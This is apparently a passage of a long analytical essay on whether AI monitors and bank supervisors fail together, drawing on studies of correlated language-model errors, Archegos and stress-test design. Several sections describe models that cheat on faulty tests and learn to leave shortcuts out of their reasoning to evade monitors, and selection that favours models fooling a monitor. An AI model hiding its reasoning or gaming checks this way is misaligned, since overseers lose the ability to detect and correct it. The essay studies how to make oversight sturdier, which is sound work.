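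Models are likely to fail together only if their mistakes have a common cause. For example, ten models trained on the same faulty tests might all learn the same shortcut, and they would all fail on the first job where it didn't work. An overseer who compared their reasoning could notice the shared shortcut if they wrote about it. But if they had learned from a penalty to leave it out, their reasoning would look much the same as that of ten models with different faults.

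## Do AI systems under common oversight fail together?

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often, using answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the study took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option. It ignored right answers because two accurate models agree on most questions even if they work very differently.

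Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both missed a question. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options each, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models in another set, where most questions had nine wrong options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

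Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met might well choose the same one. A faulty answer key also inflates the figure, especially for accurate models, because two models that both know the right answer then count as making the same mistake. Such faults may not matter much in practice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026), which tested small models on rough numerical estimates, flagged 5.5% of its questions as possibly having wrong answers. Removing them changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

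### Measuring similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure has the form

similarity = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often two models agree and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the highest possible score.

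Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, so c_exp is 64% + 1.3% = 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. If one model is split 51–49 between two options and the other 49–51, the measure counts them as agreeing about half the time instead of never.

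Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. This is bad for oversight because people will rely more on models to find mistakes as the mistakes become harder for people to find.

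Newer models still fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Chen's statistical models, fitted to how often pairs of language models failed together, predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2%.

An overseer who compares models only two at a time can miss their tendency to all fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions. All three get the first one wrong, and each also gets a different one of the remaining questions wrong. Each model is then wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, as expected if their errors were independent. But all three are also wrong together on a quarter of the questions, while independent models would all be wrong on only an eighth.

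Seventeen problems is a small number, and the answer key could be wrong for some of them, in which case every model that solved those problems would be marked wrong. This is a real possibility because Chen describes the benchmark as one of several that leading models have nearly saturated.

Similarity also depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, with 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. An older study of human forecasters found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. Two models that make different mistakes on one task may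 make the same mistakes on another, so a developer choosing a monitor should compare models on the faults the monitor needs to catch.

### Why a similar monitor adds less protection

A second monitor, like a bank's own model alongside the Fed's, helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of faults, both miss 1% when their misses are independent and 10% when they are exactly alike. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

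share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each monitor misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Correlation between the monitors' misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 10% |

The two middle rows use correlations from the same paper. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and used probes to read the judgements from the models' activations. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet choosing a different family made little difference to the share of false claims that both models accepted, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another type.

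The reason is that accuracy matters as well as difference, so a different monitor is worth having only if it is nearly as accurate as the one it replaces. In the example, suppose the developer replaces one of two similar monitors with one from another family. The correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.26, but the new monitor misses 20% of faults instead of 10%. The share of faults that both monitors miss rises from 4.2% to 5.1%.

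Adding more monitors also has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. A correlation of about 0.44 between the models' errors would be enough to produce this result.

The same arithmetic applies when a monitor resembles the model it checks. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue, without testing it, that supervising models can inherit the biases of the models they watch. Goel and colleagues tested a version of this by having nine models judge, without an answer key, whether answers from 39 models were right. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. The more similar models were often more accurate, which explains some of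 this correlation, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the larger one 51%. Kim and colleagues found the same bias in their own data. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

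In these experiments, the judge and the model were given the same question, which is not how most monitoring works. A monitor looking for sabotage in code doesn't have to write the code, and it can often run tests, so it may catch faults in work it could not have produced. Goel and colleagues accept that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. They expect similarity to play some role even then, but how large a role is still uncertain.

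Agreement between two monitors doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this problem by asking monitors about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A monitor that accepts both has made a mistake, and an overseer can see this without knowing any arithmetic. In their example, two monitors judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those, both also accept the true claim, so the overseer can be certain of six shared mistakes. The overseer can't tell the other four from correct answers. The more consistent a developer trains its monitors to be, the fewer shared mistakes this check will find.

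### A better tool for each firm, a worse result for both

If one monitor is the most accurate on the market, every developer has a reason to buy it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies the same choice among employers who rank job applicants. It shows that a shared tool can make decisions worse even if it is more accurate than the tools it replaces. This can happen without an unexpected shock that makes everyone fail together, which is the usual worry about monoculture.

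In their model, two firms hire in a random order, each taking the best remaining applicant on its list. Each firm can use its own ranking or buy a more accurate one that is also available to its rival. Suppose there are three applicants, two good and one bad. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Bad applicant ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own ranking | 10% | 30% | 60% |
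| Shared ranking | 2% | 32% | 66% |

If both firms use the shared ranking, they hire the top two names on one list, and one of them gets the bad applicant 34% of the time. If both use their own rankings, the firm that goes first hires the bad applicant 10% of the time. Otherwise, the second firm chooses between the bad applicant and the remaining good one, and using its own ranking, it chooses wrongly 25% of the time. One of the firms therefore hires the bad applicant 10% + 90% × 25% = 32.5% of the time, slightly less often than with the shared ranking.

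Neither firm can get this better result alone. The next table shows a firm's chance of hiring the bad applicant, averaged over the cases where it goes first and where it goes second.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 16.25% | 17.25% |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 9.1% | 17% |

A firm is better off with the shared ranking whatever its rival does, so both firms buy it, and each ends up with a 17% chance of a bad hire instead of 16.25%. With a shared ranking, the second firm repeats any mistake in the first firm's list, which it might have corrected by evaluating the remaining applicants independently.

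The loss in this example is small, and so are the losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate. In their case with three firms and four applicants, the average value of a hire was 0.551 with the shared ranking and 0.552 without it. In another case, the loss was about 4%. The loss disappears with some kinds of ranking error, and with others, sharing a ranking can help. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the firms get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, provided that a ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one and that no applicant is worse than an empty post. They call this reassuring, although the guarantee still allows a large loss, up to half the value.

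Kim and colleagues tested the idea on real résumés, using 20 language models to rank applicants in simulated job markets. When firms used models, they did worst at hiring the best applicants if they all used the same one. Firms did best when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models made more similar errors than randomly selected models would, but their higher accuracy more than made up for it.

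If 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models instead, about 20% got none. In simulations where each firm could hire only one person, however, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared a single model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

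The hiring result doesn't carry over directly, because monitors don't compete for applicants, but the same incentive applies. A developer that picks the most accurate monitor compares its own error rate before and after adopting it, and has no reason to consider the harm of having the same blind spots as everyone else.

### When agents see more of one another

Two experiments varied how much agents could see. In the first, Baltaji and Varshney ran the shared-pool game with and without a public record of contributions, offers to the leader and fines. They tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 as well as GPT-5.6 Luna, and gave leaders of both models three different instructions. The table shows the effect of the public record on group earnings, with and without the planted free rider.

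| Model and leader's instructions | No planted free rider | Planted free rider |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings only | −7.3% | −15.2% |
| Luna, group earnings too | no clear change | −12.4% |
| Luna, group earnings first | no clear change | no clear change |
| Haiku, own earnings only | no clear change | −4.5% |
| Haiku, group earnings too | no clear change | −6.1% |
| Haiku, group earnings first | +9.1% | −8.6% |

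The record therefore did harm mainly when someone was attacking the group. Luna leaders fined players less if they had offered points, and the record let everyone see that this worked. When the free rider was present, the other Luna players offered the leader 9 to 16 times as much if they could see the record, and under two of the three instructions they contributed about half as much to the pool. Haiku players hardly ever offered anything, but in some groups they also contributed less after seeing a free rider, even one the leader had fined.

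This result is closer to a shared failure than most of the evidence on AI, because one bad example influenced several players at once. But the record mainly changed what the players saw, not what the leader saw. Players saw all the information together, so the experiment can't show whether the free rider or the leader's leniency changed their behaviour. Apart from the planted free rider, every player in a group was also a copy of the same model. Copies are especially likely to react to a bad example in the same way, so a group of different models might have held up better.

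*Transparency as Delayed Observability in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024) describes the second experiment, in which researchers at the bank JPMorgan simulated a stock market. Two AI traders learned by trial and error alongside 24 traders that followed fixed rules. One was a market maker, which always had to offer both to buy and to sell. The other could buy, sell or wait. Each trading day lasted 390 minutes, and the researchers varied how long the two AI traders had to wait before seeing the prices and volumes of recent trades. They trained the AI traders separately for each delay and then tested them on 500 simulated days.

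With a shorter delay, the unrestricted trader earned more and the market maker earned less, because the market maker had less freedom to act on the news. Dwarakanath and colleagues defined welfare as the two traders' average profit multiplied by a measure of how equally they split the profits. By this definition, welfare was highest at a delay of 300 minutes, higher than with immediate disclosure or no disclosure.

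That definition leaves out the other 24 traders. When the two learning traders saw recent trades sooner, both offered prices closer to the market price, which made trading cheaper for everyone else. A measure that included all 26 might favour a much shorter delay. Dwarakanath and colleagues also didn't fit the simulation to any real market, so the 300-minute figure has no practical meaning outside it.

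Here too, the researchers varied what agents could see of the market, a form of mutual transparency. The simulation has no supervisor, and the results include no measure of joint failure. So neither experiment tests what happens when an overseer sees more and the agents see the same as before. Together they suggest only that an overseer that collects information should decide separately whether, and how soon, to share it with the agents.

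### Would common audits make AI developers alike?

If a common stress test can push banks toward similar loans, common audits might push AI developers toward similar models and safeguards. American rules are beginning to create the conditions for this. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. California already makes large developers publish safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

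These rules affect all three kinds of transparency. Auditors see more of each developer, developers learn from common standards how others will judge them, and they can read one another's plans in published frameworks. If developers became more alike, we would have to find out which of these caused it. A developer might copy a rival's framework because it had passed an audit, even if auditors saw nothing new.

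The rules can't explain the similarity that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues measured, because both studies were published in 2025, before any of these laws took effect. To look for other causes, Kim and colleagues estimated how much various features of a pair of models added to its rate of agreement on wrong answers. Among the 71 models, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13.5 points. Among the 349 models, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared architecture added 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy added about 5. Across all their data, these features explained between 34% and 61% of the variation between pairs.

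The link with accuracy could have several causes. If developers improve their models by training them on the same text, the models will become both more accurate and more alike. A developer may also train a model on a rival's outputs, so that it picks up the rival's mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, which rules out similarity within one company's range as the cause, but not copying between companies. Finally, developers have competed for years on the same public benchmarks, which are already a common test with consequences because good scores attract customers. If this competition made models alike, a formal audit based on a public test could do the same, though shared data and methods would produce the same pattern without any test.

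Newer results suggest that using models from different suppliers offers only modest protection. Chen found that models' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families on a mixture of tests, with almost no difference between the two on a harder test. In the study of small models on estimation questions, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

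Audits reveal little about joint failure if each one covers a single company. Kim and colleagues point to a New York City law that requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, and note that researchers have hardly studied what happens when several firms use the same algorithm. Ten employers with the same software could each pass such an audit while all rejecting the same people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that failures can also emerge between AI agents from different organisations, beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls.

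A direct test would compare developers that face the new rules with developers that don't, before and after the rules take effect. New York's rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so researchers could check whether models from companies above that line become more alike than models from companies below it. They would have to control for differences in accuracy, because the largest companies usually have the best models. They should compare safeguards as well as exam answers, since an audit is more likely to standardise how a model refuses dangerous requests than how it does mathematics.

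Even if audits did make safeguards alike, the effect on safety would depend on the threat. Suppose six developers use different safeguards, each of which fails against 10% of new attacks, independently of the others. An audit standard then leads all six to adopt one better safeguard that fails against 5%. The chance that all six fail against the same attack rises from one in a million to 5%, which is much worse for anyone who needs at least one system to keep working. But the common standard improves safety against an attacker who wants help with a weapon, because that attacker needs only one system to fail, and the chance that at least one does falls from 47% to 5%.

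## How can an overseer see more without making everyone alike?

Looking at less is a risky way for an overseer to avoid making agents alike, because it can allow large losses. The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 is an example. Archegos was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money, and it bet heavily on a handful of shares. When the bets failed, the banks that had financed them lost more than $10 billion.

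### A position nobody could see whole

Archegos mostly used total return swaps. In such a swap, a bank buys shares and passes the gains and losses on to its client, who puts up only a deposit called initial margin. A margin of 20% allows a position worth five times the deposit. In 2019, Credit Suisse cut Archegos's margin on new swaps to 7.5%, which allows a position worth more than 13 times the deposit.

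ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by the EU's securities regulator, explains how Archegos's total exposure stayed hidden. Archegos took similar positions with several banks, and each bank saw only its own. American rules exempted family offices such as Archegos from the reports that hedge funds file, and swaps didn't count toward the 5% stake at which an investor has to disclose a holding. By the end, Archegos held more than half the shares of five companies, counting its swaps, according to a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that ESMA cites.

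When those shares fell in late March, Archegos couldn't pay what it owed. The banks now had to bear the losses on the shares they had bought, so they sold them, and prices fell further. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley and UBS $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ $0.3 billion.

These banks came to share an exposure without any supervisor pushing them toward it. If six banks each hold shares equal to two days of normal trading in a company, each might expect to get out within a few days, but together they hold twelve days' worth and will all want to sell on the same morning. ESMA points out that extra margin for concentrated positions might not have covered the risk unless the banks had known one another's positions. The wider financial system coped because markets were otherwise calm and the banks had enough capital.

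More data would not have been enough. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the bank's board commissioned, found that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous". In August 2020, the bank put its potential exposure to an Archegos default at nearly $530 million, against a limit of $20 million. Archegos was also breaching a second limit, based on a severe market crash, so staff agreed to use a milder scenario. Archegos breached the limit under that one too. In the two weeks before the default, the bank returned $2.4 billion of spare margin. In February 2021, a credit analyst feared that Archegos held the same positions elsewhere and might have to sell if other banks also raised their margins, but the bank could not settle this from its own records.

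European banks already had to report every derivative trade. Looking back through those reports, ESMA found that by 26 February, Archegos's total positions with EU banks had grown to 2.5 times their level at the end of 2020. Such a warning is much easier to find when you know which name to search for. *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, says that risk officers doubted such data would prevent a repeat. Only supervisors received the reports, so the lending banks could not see Archegos's total positions.

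In the United States, firms had to start reporting these swaps in November 2021. The SEC also proposed making investors publicly disclose very large swap positions, but it dropped the proposal in June 2025, according to its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025). American supervisors can therefore see more than they could in 2021, but lenders still depend largely on what clients tell them.

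### Tests without automatic penalties

A supervisor can keep its full view but stop automatically penalizing what it sees. Agents then have less reason to adapt because the results affect them less. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, proposed this for American banks. The Fed would keep testing banks and publishing their results, but a fixed rule would set their capital buffers. Most banks other than the largest global banks would hold the current minimum buffer of 2.5%. The largest global banks with large trading businesses would face a further requirement linked to their trading risks, and in exceptional cases the Fed could order a particular bank to hold more. Because no requirement would depend directly on the test, the Fed could keep its models private, change them quickly and run as many scenarios as it liked.

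The plan would make capital requirements less sensitive to risk, as Barr concedes. Suppose two banks of the same size would lose 2.5 and 5 in a crisis. A buffer based on the test requires each bank to hold what it would lose. A flat rule that raises the same total requires 3.75 from each, which is too much for the safer bank and too little for the riskier one.

The Fed has run some tests that don't set capital requirements, including one with high inflation during a recession and one in which large non-bank firms fail. These helped it understand a wider range of risks, but nobody has shown that banks stay more varied under such tests. Before 2020, no formula linked the test to capital requirements, though the Fed could still reject a bank's dividend plans, and American banks' lending was already converging. Investors would still react to the published results. A fixed capital rule would also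 apply to all banks, so they could crowd into assets for which it requires little capital.

Credit Suisse's experience shows the risk of removing consequences altogether. Its staff had the right to demand more margin from Archegos but kept finding reasons not to. A supervisor could commit to investigating every bad result and recording why it did or didn't act, without deciding in advance what the bank must do. Banks would still have to take the test seriously, but the remedy could differ between banks.

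The Fed's final rules of September 2026 keep the link between the test and capital. 鲍 quotes Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the think tank Better Markets, who argued at the time that the test had become too hollow to set capital and should instead be a flexible tool for finding weaknesses.

### More scenarios and more models

Til Schuermann, who helped design the early American stress tests, argues in another Risk.net article, *US Fed urged to curb reliance on its own stress-test models*, that the Fed relies too heavily on its own models and should also use banks' internal projections. Extra models and extra scenarios solve different problems, though they are often proposed together.

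Adding scenarios makes the test less likely to miss a shock. In 2023, the Fed's main scenario had interest rates falling, as they usually do in a recession, while central banks were raising them quickly to fight inflation. The invented figures below show how a bank's losses might depend on what it holds.

| Portfolio | Loss if rates fall | Loss if rates rise | Worse of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
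| All loans | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Half loans, half bonds | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All bonds | −2 (a gain) | 6 | 6 | 2 |

If the supervisor tests only falling rates, every bank can look best by holding bonds, and they all lose 6 when rates rise. Adding a test of rising rates helps only if the supervisor counts the worse result, because bonds still look best on the average of the two. The Fed's new rule for large trading banks takes the better approach by counting the larger loss from two market shocks.

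But the banks all face the same two scenarios, so they would now all choose the half-and-half portfolio. They would be safer against a change in interest rates and just as alike as before.

Giving weight to each bank's own model could make the cheapest response differ between banks, but it also rewards optimistic estimates. Suppose the supervisor projects a loss of 8 and the bank projects 4. If the requirement is the average, 6, each point the bank cuts from its estimate lowers the requirement by half a point. If the requirement is the higher figure, the bank gains nothing by lowering its estimate further, but the requirement again depends only on the supervisor's model, which is the same for every bank. The supervisor can therefore expect both more variety and more gaming as the bank's own model counts for more.

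Close review can limit the gaming, but it takes a lot of skilled staff. Barr recalls that in 2009, supervisors examined the data and assumptions behind banks' loss estimates and discussed them repeatedly with each bank, which made the estimates more credible.

### A date nobody can predict

An overseer can also make its checks harder to anticipate by choosing their dates at random. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, a blog post opposing publication of the Fed's models, proposes this for the whole stress test, so that banks can't adjust their balance sheets for one known day. The Federal Reserve applies the same idea by using a wider window of possible dates for its market shock.

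A wider window makes temporary hedges more expensive. If a hedge costs $10 million a month, a bank would pay $50 million to cover the old five-month window and $120 million to cover the full year. A bank that pays for the full year would have real protection in a crash, at least for as long as it could afford to renew the hedge. Barr notes that short-term hedges once cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, until supervisors dealt with the practice.

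Checking banks on random dates works against temporary gaming but has little effect on banks converging on the same assets. If every bank holds a large stock of loans whose risk the model understates, and holds them all year, the supervisor will find the same loans whenever it looks.

It can also be unfair to a bank that happened to hold an unusual position on the chosen day. Averaging over four random days would halve the effect of luck if positions on those days were unrelated, but it would require collecting four sets of data. Banks would probably object. In *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency*, the Financial Services Forum, a lobby for the largest banks, opposed even moving the main test date from December to September, saying the change would make projections more volatile and cause major operational problems.

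### Publishing later, or only totals

An overseer doesn't have to share everything it collects. If rivals can't see a bank's positions, they can't copy them or rush to sell before the bank does.

Money and Banking gives an example from the Depression. In early 1932, a new government agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, began lending to distressed American banks, and failures slowed for a while. That July, Congress required the agency to report the borrowers' names and then released them. Banks became reluctant to borrow for fear of looking weak, and a larger wave of failures followed. Much else went wrong in those months, so we can't attribute the whole wave to the release of the names, but the government could have overseen the loans just as well without publishing them so soon.

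Delaying disclosure has limits, since members of the Fed's interest-rate committee changed how they spoke even though the public would not read the transcripts for five years. Sharing only totals may work better than delay when the aim is to warn lenders about a shared exposure. In a case like Archegos, a supervisor could tell each bank how much the firm had borrowed overall without revealing which other banks had lent to it or what they held.

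The warning would have to come early enough for banks to respond gradually. On the evening of 25 March 2021, according to Credit Suisse's report, Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of equity. It asked them to hold off while it sold gradually. The banks refused, and Credit Suisse declared a default and began selling the next morning. If the banks had seen the same figures in January, they might have raised margins step by step instead of rushing to sell.

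### Judging results

Prat found that watching an agent's actions can do harm, but watching their consequences does not. This suggests that an overseer could also set the result an agent must achieve and leave the method open, so that agents can satisfy the overseer in different ways. This suits work in which results come quickly and often, such as a factory's output or a lender's ordinary credit card losses.

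Judging a fund by its results works badly for rare disasters. A fund with a 1% chance of collapse each year has a 90% chance of ten clean years in a row. By the end of 2020, Archegos had grown about twentyfold in eight years. Credit Suisse's staff cited its strong performance as a reason to keep it as a client, but they could have seen the danger only by looking at its positions.

### Keeping AI monitors informative

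An AI developer can come closest to Barr's plan by reading a model's chain of thought without using it in the training reward. Training then doesn't reward the model for leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning. The best evidence for this is Google's comparison run, in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning and mentions of hacking held steady. But the developer gives up a quick way of discouraging bad behaviour. When a monitor catches a model cheating on a faulty test, the developer has to repair the test, which is slower than penalising the reasoning.

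A developer can also reserve a monitor for evaluation and keep it out of both training and the choice of which model to release. In the earlier example of 100 candidate models, selection left 73, of which 13 were cheats. A reserved monitor that caught half of all cheats, whether or not they wrote about cheating, would flag six or seven of these, and the developer would learn that some of the remaining models still cheat.

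If the developer discards the versions that the reserved monitor flags and carries on, it starts selecting for models that fool that monitor too. Even yes-or-no verdicts add up, since ten of them are enough to single out one version among 1,024. It would be better to stop, find out why the models cheat, and check the repaired version with a fresh monitor. But good monitors are expensive, and one held back for evaluation doesn't protect anyone in daily use.

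If monitors differ from the model and from one another, it is harder for one trick to fool them all, and they are less likely to all miss the same fault. Models from different companies share many errors, so using a monitor from another company may not be enough. Monitors can differ more if they look at different evidence. For example, one might read the model's reasoning, another might see only its actions, and a third might run the code.

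How the developer combines monitors matters as much as how different the monitors are. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of faults and flag 2% of good work, independently of each other.

| When the developer investigates | Faults caught | Good work flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor flags it | 90% | 2% |
| Both flag it | 81% | 0.04% |
| Either flags it | 99% | 4% |

Having a second monitor check only what the first has flagged saves a lot of work, but the pair then catches fewer faults than the first monitor would alone. To catch more faults, the developer has to have both monitors check everything and accept about twice as many false alarms. If each monitor catches 90% of faults, the pair would catch 99% if their misses were independent, but about 96% if their misses had a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found for one type of probe on related models.

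As of 2026, developers only partly follow these practices. Google and OpenAI both say that they don't penalise what their leading models write in their reasoning, though Google's accident shows that this can happen despite the policy. Those commitments concern training, so a developer could keep them and still use the same monitor to choose between model versions. OpenAI's layered monitoring system combines different kinds of evidence, but if the later layers examine only what the activation probes flag, the system is closer to the second row of the table than the third.

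Six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, who could help with reserved monitors. If an auditor kept its own monitor away from the developer, it would be much harder for the developer to train against that monitor, deliberately or by accident.

### The case against secrecy

Several of these designs require an overseer to withhold information from the people it judges, which raises serious objections. Most countries publish their tax laws, even though this helps people avoid tax, because few people would accept a tax bill if the tax office refused to explain how it calculated the amount.

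The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation made a legal version of this argument, which Money and Banking describes and opposes. The committee considers stress-test models and scenarios to be rules because they determine what banks must do in future. American law generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before applying it. Barr's plan would avoid the legal problem because the test would no longer set requirements. It would not fully resolve the complaint about fairness, since the Fed could still order an individual bank to hold more capital based partly on a model the bank had never seen.

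Secrecy also protects an overseer from criticism it deserves. If a coding error doubled the projected losses on one type of loan, a bank with many such loans would see only that its total looked high, and would have little evidence for an appeal. If a supervisor treated two similar banks differently, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had used good judgement, made a mistake or done somebody a favour. People with discretion can also use it to be lenient, as Credit Suisse's risk staff did for a client the bank was afraid of losing. A supervisor under political pressure could do the same, and if its model were secret, nobody outside would know.

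Bowman expects openness to make the Fed's stress test fairer and more effective and to strengthen market discipline, according to *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'* (Hintze, 2026). The Bank Policy Institute argues that opening both models and scenarios to comment would have considerable benefits and few drawbacks.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders contribute. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reports that two provisions of the final framework came from public comments. A Federal Reserve memo describes how the Fed also changed its 2026 scenarios after inviting comments, including by reducing the shocks to some securities and commodities. Barr would expect these smaller shocks if comments mostly push the test in one direction. But the Fed was also using newer data, and the smaller shocks may simply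 have been more realistic. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed finalizes annual stress test scenarios for large banks* (2026) describes the final scenarios as substantially similar to the proposed ones.

However, the Federal Reserve received only five comments, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. If hardly anyone outside the banks takes part, a public process may find the errors that cost banks money but miss the others.

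An overseer can answer some of these objections without publishing a model in use. It could release each model after retiring it, though that would help banks game the next one if the two are similar. It could also let independent experts inspect the current model in confidence and hear appeals, but the public would then have to trust those experts, many of whom would have worked for banks or hope to.

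Outsiders can also test an overseer without learning its rule. An auditor could plant 100 acts of sabotage in an AI developer's records and count how many the developer's monitor catches. If the monitor catches 60, its true detection rate for that kind of sabotage is probably between 50% and 70%. A bank supervisor could run its model on the past portfolios of banks that failed and banks that survived, then publish how often the model was wrong. Neither test would reveal much that agents could use against the overseer, but both cover only the kinds of failure someone has already thought of.
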